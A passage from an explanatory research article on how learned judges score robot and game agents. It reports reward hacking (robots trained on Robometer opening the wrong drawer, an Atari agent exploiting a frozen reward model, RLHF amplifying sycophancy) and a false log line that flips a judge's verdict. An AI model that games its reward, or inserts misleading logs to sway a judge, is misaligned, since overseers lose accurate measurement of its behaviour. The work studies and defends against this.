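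In a separate video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three judges gave it high rewards because it was moving the lid towards the table. In another, GPT-5 and ReWiND kept raising the reward while a robot spilled nuts outside a plate.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures. Robots can break things, so people avoid causing failures and often discard the recordings of those that occur. In the recordings that remain, movement towards the goal nearly always ends in success, so a judge can learn to reward the movement instead of the success. The judge has much the same problem as the coin agent, since the right rule and a simpler one both fit nearly all of its training examples.

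To test this diagnosis, they added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. On tool use and pouring, videos weren't enough, but adding frame-by-frame rewards for the failed attempts improved agreement by about 10 percent.

These gains support the diagnosis, but the examples showed failures at the same tasks GPT-5 then judged, so the gains show that a judge can use information about known failures, which is easier than recognising a new kind. The fall in agreement from simple to complex tasks may also have other causes. People may rank attempts at tool use less consistently, and the decisive moment may be shorter or harder to see.

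Tian and colleagues consider the objection that cameras can't record forces or touch. They reply that people can judge these attempts accurately without that information. They also discuss using a judge's uncertainty to discount doubtful scores, but argue that recordings of successes alone give little basis for estimating how often the judge approves a failure.

### How reliably do the newest general models see?

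General models have improved since those robot tests, the oldest of which date from 2023. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

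The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. The stricter measure is more relevant to a judge of probes, because a good set of probes also consists of similar scenes that differ in one thing.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. So a designer can't count on longer reasoning to fix a judge's visual errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, including some about counting and tracking objects.

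Models misread the scenes in both sets of questions more often than they would misread ordinary ones. Kelly and colleagues, for example, built their test from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. Neither benchmark measures how well a model judges an agent's entire attempt. Still, such basic errors make it unsafe to assume that a new model can detect whether a character touched a coin just because it can solve hard math problems.

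### Why a robust judge can still have unequal errors

A less accurate judge doesn't always produce a worse agent. Du and colleagues trained robots to insert a large gear by copying only the recordings that a judge had marked as successes. Flamingo, a broadly pretrained judge, was about 4 points less accurate than a purpose-built detector, but robots trained on its choices succeeded nearly as often, 30 percent of the time compared with 33 percent. In simulated tasks, however, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges tended to train more successful agents, with a correlation of 0.83.

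A test of misgeneralization compares success in two kinds of environment, so it matters whether the judge makes the same errors in both. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of attempts in each. If the judge mislabels 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, the measured success rate will be 86 percent. If a new camera angle raised both error rates to 10 percent, which is roughly what happened to Flamingo's overall error rate on gear insertions, the measured success rate would fall to 82 percent. The agent would seem to have become worse even though its behaviour had not changed.

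Equal balanced accuracy would not guarantee a fair comparison either, because it doesn't distinguish missed successes from failures marked as successes. Suppose an agent collects the coin in 20 percent of test levels, and the judge's balanced accuracy is 90 percent. If the judge misses 20 percent of successes and approves no failures, the measured success rate will be 16 percent. If it recognises every success but approves 20 percent of failures, the measured rate will be 36 percent.

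The comparison can go wrong even if changing the scene doesn't affect how the judge scores any particular kind of attempt. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 2 percent of falls into pits and 40 percent of runs that reach the wall without the coin. In the narrow training levels, an agent that reaches the wall has also touched the coin, so nearly all failures are falls, and the judge approves about 2 percent of them. Now suppose the coin is moved, and an agent that learned to run to the wall fails every time, 90 percent of the time by running past the coin and 10 percent by falling. The judge approves about 36 percent of these attempts, so the measured success rate is about 36 percent even though the agent never collected the coin.

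## Can training exploit the judge's errors even when the environment stays the same?

Even if the coin stays in the same place, the judge may have to score unfamiliar scenes, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. An untrained agent mostly falls into pits, so a judge that recognises falls will look accurate. As the agent improves, it starts to produce near misses and shortcuts that may be new to the judge. If the judge scores some of these too highly, training makes them more common.

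This problem predates pretrained judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result by Ibarz and colleagues, who finished training a reward model for an Atari video game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's reward from the frozen model kept rising, but its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend training the reward model alongside the agent, so that people can correct each error as the agent finds it. But a fair comparison between arms needs a frozen judge, which leaves the judge's errors uncorrected throughout training.

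Testing the judge beforehand offers only limited protection. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the error is an average over one set of examples, while optimization can concentrate on the examples with the largest errors in the agent's favour. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 in 1,000 attempts by an untrained agent, always because it approves a jump that passes just over the coin. The judge is 99.9 percent accurate on those attempts, but an agent that learns to make that jump every time earns full reward and never touches the coin.

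Experiments with language models give similar results. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models tended to cause this kind of exploitation when they were accurate on other models' outputs but not on those of the model being trained. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports better results from retraining the reward model every few updates, with more weight on examples that resemble the agent's current behaviour.

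### Comparing the judge's score with the true score

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, using only a judge's running estimate of progress as the reward. Each robot began with random actions. The paper compares perceived success, the judge's highest progress estimate during an attempt, with true success, the highest true reward during the attempt, averaging both over attempts. If both are low, the judge correctly gave the robot's failures low scores, but those scores gave the robot too little to learn from. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has found behaviour that the judge wrongly scores as success.

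With GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, perceived success was high but true success was low in most failures. Robots reached a 50 percent success rate on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. They reached that rate on 24 tasks with the team's own judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning before each score. When training with this judge failed, perceived and true success were usually both low.

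Schroeder and colleagues also retrained their judge without recordings of real failures, but kept successful recordings played partly backwards. Robots exploited this judge more often. This supports Tian and colleagues' explanation that judges become too generous because they have seen too few failures. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so robots more often learned too little.

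Perceived success uses the highest estimate in each attempt, so one misread frame is enough to raise it. An erratic judge can therefore look exploited even if the robot has learned nothing. Measuring perceived success for the untrained robot as well would give a baseline.

An experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* suggests that false positives do more damage in training than missed successes. A simulated robot had to pick up a can and put it in a set place, and Qwen3-VL judged whether it had succeeded. Before training the robot, the researchers tested the judge on three successful demonstrations, cut off at every possible point. It approved all the completed clips but also 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones.

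They then had a second model rewrite the judge's instruction repeatedly, and kept a new version only if it raised

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognised).

Because successes had a small weight, false positives counted far more than misses. With the final instruction, the judge approved none of the unfinished clips but missed 31.2 percent of the completed ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from 87 to 84 percent, yet robots trained with this instruction succeeded more often.

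If the judge's error rates had stayed constant during training, the new instruction should have been slightly worse. But a robot can learn to produce the failures that the judge approves, which raises the false positive rate as training goes on. Missed successes slow learning, but they don't reward the robot for doing something else.

The researchers chose the instruction using the same clips, which all came from successful demonstrations, so the false positive rate of zero may not hold for a trained robot's failures. They also warn that an instruction could prove too closely fitted to the demonstrations if the visual conditions later change. One of their optimized instructions called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge perceived it as red. Such an instruction might work well in training but badly in a held-out environment.

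### Opening the wrong drawer

Comparing perceived with true success reveals when an agent fails but the judge approves. It is worse at revealing when an agent gets better at the task while also becoming more prone to a particular mistake. Luo and colleagues built their evaluation, CriticHack, around such a case.

A simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the judge never receives.

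The robot first learned by imitating demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, this starting policy succeeded 17.2 percent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it for 5,040 attempts each. One group of copies learned from Robometer, which estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. A second group learned from RoboReward, and a third learned from a true reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened. Training did not change the judges, and every group received a single reward at the end of each attempt, so the rewards did not differ in timing. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

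| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate looked satisfactory with all of these rewards, but training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward (95 percent interval, 5.4 to 13.0). Every Robometer run had a larger increase in these failures than every true-reward run (p = 0.008 in a permutation test). Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

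The researchers also compared individual attempts before and after training, using the same random seed for both. In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, five Robometer runs turned 302 attempts that had failed in ways other than choosing the wrong object into successes, and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned aimless attempts into purposeful ones, some of which went to the wrong drawer.

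Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use a related measure for models that answer questions about images. They calculate the failure rate among answers that earn more reward than the original model's answers. If it exceeds the overall failure rate, they conclude that training created new failures. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the measure doesn't check whether the original answer had already failed. Tracking how each attempt's outcome changes does check this.

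The behaviour also appeared when a real robot arm ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with the policies from each reward. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials with the starting policy, 24.2 percent after Robometer training and 10.0 percent after training on the true reward. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the true reward. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a wide interval of about 4 to 25 points. This difference makes it unlikely that the policies had merely learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator.

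### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a judge is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which would normally be reassuring. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

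The overall figure is a weighted average. If S stands for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for other failures, then

AUROC(S against all failures) = λ · AUROC(S against W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S against N),

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Here, 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind, so λ was 0.17, and the AUROC against other failures was 0.914. The sum is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer are easy to reject, and there were almost five times as many of them, so they hid the judge's weakness.

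To find out what Robometer was missing, the researchers scored the same videos under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer therefore responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward made the same mistake.

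Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, had noticed a similar fault in RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward when a robot picked up the wrong object. They report that a real robot trained with RoboReward reached 55 percent success, compared with 85 percent with Robometer. Robometer's training had included videos paired with instructions for other tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

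### Which outcomes training makes more common

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61, so it may seem odd that training increased both. The explanation comes from a standard formula for training that keeps the agent close to its starting policy π₀. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(τ) is the judge's score for an attempt τ, and the average E is over attempts by the new policy. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀. KL is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the same attempts, and β sets the size of the penalty.

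Both terms are averages over the same attempts, so they combine into one:

−β · E[log( π(τ) / (π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)) )].

This is highest when π has the same shape as the expression it is divided by, which gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

The best policy therefore makes the same attempts as the starting policy but makes the high-scoring ones more often. Adding up all the attempts with a given outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, gives the new frequency of that outcome:

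p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c) / M,

where p₀(c) is its old frequency, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over starting attempts with that outcome, and M is the average over all starting attempts. If β is large, the policy moves only a little and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Then

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts) / β).

So under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts, even if success scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

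On the drawer task, the starting attempts had a mean score of only 0.32, because most achieved very little. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above that. With β = 2, the formula predicts that successes would grow from 17.2 to about 20 percent of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14.1 to about 16 percent, while the share of other failures would shrink.

Under strong training, the exponential gives the most weight to the very highest scores, so the mean matters less. If wrong-object failures have those scores, they eventually replace successes too. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that shaped the robot's movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This looks like the collapse in the Atari game. The drawer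 result may therefore be an earlier stage of the same process, when success is still rising.

The formula is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. The researchers chose β to match the rise in reward that training had produced. For Robometer, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. For another reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by that of a classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 15.5. The formula only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas real training also produces new behaviour.

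### Predicting the result for three arrangements of cubes

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the mean rewards of these two outcomes instead of comparing each with the mean for all attempts.

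Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. When the target was in the first position, stacking it scored 0.55 on average, while stacking the decoy scored 0.67. As the rule predicted, decoy stacking increased, from 20 to 69 percent of attempts.

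The researchers then swapped the cubes, which put the target in the position Robometer favoured. They predicted that decoy stacking would not increase, and it fell from 18 percent to zero.

In the third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacked blue decoys. The robot's choice of position barely depended on the decoy's colour, so the researchers averaged over both colours and found that the target's position earned more reward. They again predicted that decoy stacking would not increase, and it fell from 18 percent to zero.

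The third prediction is the most informative, because applying the rule to each colour separately would have predicted more stacking of the near-red decoy. It also shows that applying the rule requires first working out which outcomes compete, which depends on how the policy chooses.

### A check before training, and a repair

The same calculation can test a judge. An experimenter runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, scores it with the judge, and compares the mean reward for wrong-object failures with the mean for the outcomes they compete with. If the failures have the higher mean, the experimenter can expect training to make them more common. This took 120 to 512 attempts in Luo and colleagues' studies, about a tenth or less of a single training run. Without a simulator, a person could label that many videos by hand.

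The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made it before training in seven of them. That is a strong record, but the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and several share a starting policy. The check also works only for mistakes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy sometimes makes. A coin agent that begins with random play may never reach the wall, so it would produce no coin-skipping runs to score. Repeating the check on partly trained agents might reveal the problem, but perhaps only after they had begun to learn the mistake.

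If the judge fails the check, training more gently only makes the mistake grow more slowly. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction didn't help either, because the resulting scores were higher for wrong-object failures than for successes.

The repair that worked changed the pictures. After each attempt, the researchers restored the simulator's saved states, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The mean score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27.

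Robots trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the true one. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had increased decoy stacking, the robots stopped stacking the decoy altogether and their success rate rose from 19 to 82 percent. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the new images alone can't explain the improvement.

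A simpler repair is to give no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. On the drawer task, training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also shifted another drawer by more than a millimetre.

Moving objects back requires a simulator and a list of the objects that should not move. It would not help in the coin game, where a judge might approve a run to the wall even though the agent had moved nothing else. That error would need a different fix, such as showing the judge the moment when the character passes the coin.

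### A faulty reward that looks like a misgeneralized goal

Robots trained on rewards from the judge, Robometer, opened the wrong drawer more often, and this increase is evidence of reward misspecification. The scene was the same in training and testing, and Robometer rewarded opening the wrong drawer throughout training. Robots trained on the true reward opened it only slightly more often than before, and changing only the frames that Robometer scored removed nearly all of the increase. The behaviour looks like a clear case of goal misgeneralization because a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer has the skill and seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

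The robot could not have misread the word "middle" either, because only the judge received the instruction. The robot's policy received camera images and joint readings. But some wrong-object failures need another explanation, because the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent of attempts before any judge had scored it, and training on the true reward didn't remove this behavior.

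An experimenter could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the cubes. In both rows of this table, the target was always in the first position. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the trained robots stacked the decoy.

| Decoys in training | True reward | Robometer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red only | 0% | 69% |
| Near-red and blue | 0% | 0% |

Robots trained on the true reward stacked no decoys even in the narrower set of training scenes, so the 69 percent came from Robometer's reward. Adding the blue decoy helped because Robometer scored it correctly, and this changed which position earned more on average. Without the true-reward runs, the more varied scenes would seem to have corrected a misgeneralized goal.

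These runs have the same four experimental arms as the design described earlier, but they don't test goal misgeneralization, because Luo and colleagues tested each robot in the arrangement it had trained on. Even the robots that never stacked a decoy may have learned to take whichever cube is in the first position, which would have earned the same reward as looking for the red one. Swapping the cubes after training would show which of the two goals a robot had learned.

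## How can the agent be measured when the judge fails on the same test?

When a judge scores a test, an agent's result depends on how often each outcome occurs and how often the judge passes it (counts it as a success). The judge's pass rate is therefore

pass rate = Σ p(c) · q(c), summed over the possible outcomes c,

where p(c) is the share of the agent's attempts that end in outcome c, and q(c) is the share of those attempts that the judge passes. The experimenter wants to know how often the agent succeeds, but that is only one of the numbers in the sum.

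### How a 37-point difference can shrink to 2

In the four-arm example, one judge-trained agent collected the coin in 28 percent of held-out levels after narrow training, and the other in 65 percent after varied training. This example uses the same two agents but has no record from the game program, so only the judge scores them. The table separates their failures into runs to the wall that skip the coin and other failures, such as falls. All the numbers are invented.

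| Outcome | Narrow agent | Varied agent | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 28% | 65% | 80% |
| Runs to the wall without it | 62% | 15% | 60% |
| Fails in another way | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Judge's pass rate | 60.1% | 62.0% | |

The narrow agent's score, for example, is 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.601.

The two scores differ by only 1.9 points. The varied agent gains 29.6 points from extra pickups but loses 28.2 because it makes far fewer runs to the wall, most of which the judge passes. An experimenter who relied on the judge would conclude that varied levels had hardly helped.

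If the judge passed more than 64 percent of runs to the wall, the narrow agent would score higher than the varied one. Real judges can be this inaccurate. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied that threshold to attempts at the drawer task, it passed 73 percent of successes and 89 percent of attempts that opened the wrong drawer. With those rates in the table, the narrow agent would score 76 percent and the varied agent 62 percent.

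A simulator's own record avoids the problem, although someone still has to write a rule that turns the record into outcomes. In the cube task, Luo and colleagues counted a success only if the red cube was within 6 millimetres of the right position, tilted by no more than 20 degrees, and touching the block but not the gripper for the last three control steps. Such cut-offs are partly arbitrary, so several are worth trying. In the drawer task, they tried cut-offs from 5 to 40 millimetres for how far the wrong drawer had to move, and their main result held throughout.

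### Correcting the score with known error rates

Without such a record, experimenters can try to correct the judge's score. The standard method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of successes it passes, and its specificity, the share of failures it rejects. If p is the judge's pass rate, and success and failure are the only outcomes, solving the pass-rate formula for the true success rate θ gives

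θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Experimenters estimate the two error rates from attempts with known outcomes. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the success rate differs between the labelled attempts and the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That condition fails in the coin game because "failure" covers both falls and runs to the wall, and the two agents differ in their mix of these failures. The judge treats each type of failure the same way for both agents, but its overall specificity is 48 percent for the narrow agent and 71 percent for the varied one.

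The next table applies the formula with error rates from different places. On the training levels, the judge is assumed to pass 95 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, since nearly all failures there are falls.

| Source of the error rates | Narrow agent | Varied agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Training levels | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| Held-out levels, both agents pooled | 44% | 49% | 5 points |
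| Held-out levels, each agent separately | 28% | 65% | 37 points |

Error rates from the training levels make almost no difference, because the judge looked excellent there. Pooling the two agents' attempts doesn't help much either. If both agents get the same correction, the estimated gap is simply

(pass rate of A − pass rate of B) / J.

So if the judge ranks the agents in the wrong order, a shared correction keeps that order and makes the gap look larger.

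*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real judges. Two language models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95 percent interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

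Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction. In the coin example, J is 0.28 for the narrow agent and 0.51 for the varied one, so this check would clearly warn against the shared correction.

Using each agent's own error rates removes the bias but can leave a lot of noise. Suppose the experimenters have 100 labelled successes, 100 labelled failures and 1,000 further verdicts for the narrow agent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points for the corrected success rate. If people instead labelled 200 random attempts and counted the successes, the standard error would be about 3 points.

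The correction can beat simple counting if the judge is accurate enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' result implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 percent on both, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The formula also can't recover failures that the judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no failures in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, and concludes that only independent human data could bound the true failure rate.

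### Labelling a few attempts and judging the rest

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many verdicts with a few human labels. Counting successes and passes as 1 and everything else as 0, the version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) estimates the success rate as

λ · (mean verdict on unlabelled attempts) + mean of (true outcome − λ · verdict) on labelled attempts,

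where λ sets how much weight the verdicts get. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge passes 60.1 percent of several thousand attempts by the narrow agent. People label 200 more attempts, chosen at random, and find that 28 percent succeeded, while the judge passed 60.1 percent of them. The judge therefore overstated success by 32.1 points, and subtracting this from its overall pass rate gives 28 percent.

For any fixed λ, this estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is, provided the labelled attempts are a random sample from the same agent on the same test. In the example, the judge understates the varied agent's success rate by 3 points. If the experimenters applied that correction to the narrow agent, they would estimate its success rate at 63 percent. Fiedler shows that adapting the method to share labels between models turns it back into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

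A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. With λ at 1 and 200 labels, the narrow agent's standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 3.2 for simply counting successes. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the noise. Fiedler gives the best value as approximately

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)),

which is 0.23 for the narrow agent and 0.50 for the varied one. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge then saves only 6 percent of the labels needed for the narrow agent and 26 percent for the varied one. The labels provide most of the information, and the judge helps least with the agent it misjudges most.

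In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 24 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval. So the method is more robust than a shared correction, but it doesn't make a very poor judge safe to use.

Robot researchers have used the same method with a simulator in place of the judge. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, paired each real trial with a simulated trial of the same scene and added many more simulated trials. They needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials to get equally tight bounds on success, but the method saved no real trials when the simulator differed too much from reality.

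The choice of which attempts to label also matters. Experimenters can't group attempts by true outcome before labelling them, but they can group them by environment, by the judge's verdict, or by an easily checked clue such as whether the final frame shows the wall. They then label a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. In the example, only 37 percent of the narrow agent's passed attempts are real successes, and labelling only those attempts would miss the 14 percent of its rejected attempts that also succeeded. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose attempts for labelling in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after one or more judges have scored them.

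The coin comparison needs few labels. With 50 random labels per agent and no judge, the 95 percent interval for the 37-point gap would run from about 19 to 55 points. This interval applies only to these two agents. For a claim about training methods, the number of training runs is again likely to matter more than the number of labels.

### Testing the judge with scripted rollouts

Experimenters can also test the judge without the trained agent. A person or a short program plays each held-out level in several ways, such as collecting the coin, jumping over it and running to the wall, or falling into a pit. The outcomes of these scripted rollouts are known before the judge scores them, so experimenters can measure q(c) for each outcome in each kind of level. They can also produce as many examples as they like of a failure that the agent rarely makes.

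Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for this test. *FailBench* (2026) tested vision-language judges on recorded robot attempts and found that they mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object. But *VISOR* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT models sometimes judged such attempts successful, Gemini more often than GPT, and Robometer barely distinguished such attempts from successes in the drawer task. *FailBench* also found that the same judge could do well on one set of recordings and badly on another from the same class of robot arm.

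Some errors in *FailBench* came from the camera angle or a vague definition of success. *FailBench* also reports, from an informal inspection, that Gemma 4, the best open model tested, often named the detail that was in doubt and then passed the attempt anyway. Gemma 4 also passed attempts at tasks that the scene made impossible, such as one where a bowl was upside down throughout. A scripted test should therefore include ambiguous camera views and impossible goals as well as obvious failures.

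Robometer's scores show how much error rates can change with the scene, even for the same task and policy. In simulation, it scored the starting policy's successes and wrong-drawer failures about equally, at just over 0.6. When Luo and colleagues used it to score videos of that policy on a real robot, successes averaged 0.34 and wrong-drawer failures 0.59. The real trials included only 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer failures, but using Robometer's error rates from simulation to correct its scores on the robot would clearly have been risky.

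The best check is whether the judge can tell a scripted success from a scripted failure in the same level. Accuracy pooled over many levels may mostly reflect which levels are easy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found this pattern when GPT-5 scored several answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. In a related test with pairs of answers, choosing the judge's preferred answer achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement over random choice when the judge compared the two directly, but only 21 percent when it scored each one separately.

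Knowing the three pass rates exactly isn't enough to calculate an agent's success rate from its score. A score of 60.1 percent is consistent with an agent that collects the coin 73 percent of the time and otherwise falls into pits, but also with one that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time and almost always runs to the wall. The varied agent's score of 62 percent is consistent with success rates from 10 to 76 percent, so the scores don't show which agent is better.

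One way out is to have the judge name the outcome instead of answering yes or no. Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend their correction to several categories. If M is a table of how often the judge gives each answer for each true outcome, the estimated outcome frequencies are

M⁻¹ · (frequencies of the judge's answers).

This allows for agents that fail in different ways, but the judge's answers must differ between those failures. If its answers are nearly the same for pickups and runs to the wall, two columns of M are almost identical, and inverting M greatly magnifies small errors.

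Scripted attempts may also look different from the agent's. A program might run smoothly to the coin, while a trained agent jitters and doubles back. Labelling a few dozen of the agent's own attempts in each kind of level would show whether the scripted pass rates apply to the agent.

### Giving the agent and the judge different views

A simulator can render the same moment separately for the agent and the judge, so changing one view need not affect the other. Luo and colleagues, for example, used a separate camera for the judge.

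To test whether a new background confuses the coin agent, an experimenter can show the agent frames with the new background and show the judge the same events with the familiar one. The judge's pass rate for each type of outcome should then stay about the same, so a change in the score reflects a change in the agent's behaviour. The score still doesn't measure that change correctly, because the agent might replace falls with runs to the wall, which the judge would pass more often.

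In the reverse test, the agent's frames stay the same and the judge scores each recording twice, once with each background. The agent's behaviour is identical, so any difference between the two verdicts comes from the judge. This test needs no labels, but it can't show which verdict is correct. The experimenters should compare verdicts attempt by attempt, because new misses and new false positives could cancel out in the average.

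The judge's written input needs the same care. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate. The right arm never took the pen, and a Qwen judge correctly failed the attempt. Adding a false log line saying the task was complete reversed the verdict. If only one condition in an experiment supplies such logs, its agents could seem better without behaving differently.

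Separate views work well for backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. They are less useful when the coin moves, because the judge's frames must show where the coin is for the judge to detect whether the agent touched it. Changing the judge's frames after the attempt can sometimes help, as with the re-rendered reward in the drawer task, but only if the experimenter knows what to change.

### Does a second judge help?

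A second judge is easy to add, but it can make the same mistakes as the first, even if it is a different model. On the drawer task, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same mean score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts, so it would not have caught Robometer's mistake. Both visual judges are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, which may be part of the reason.

Models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, while the best single model scored 71.8 percent. If each model had kept its error pattern but erred independently of the others, the majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent.

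Kohli summarises this with a formula for the effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

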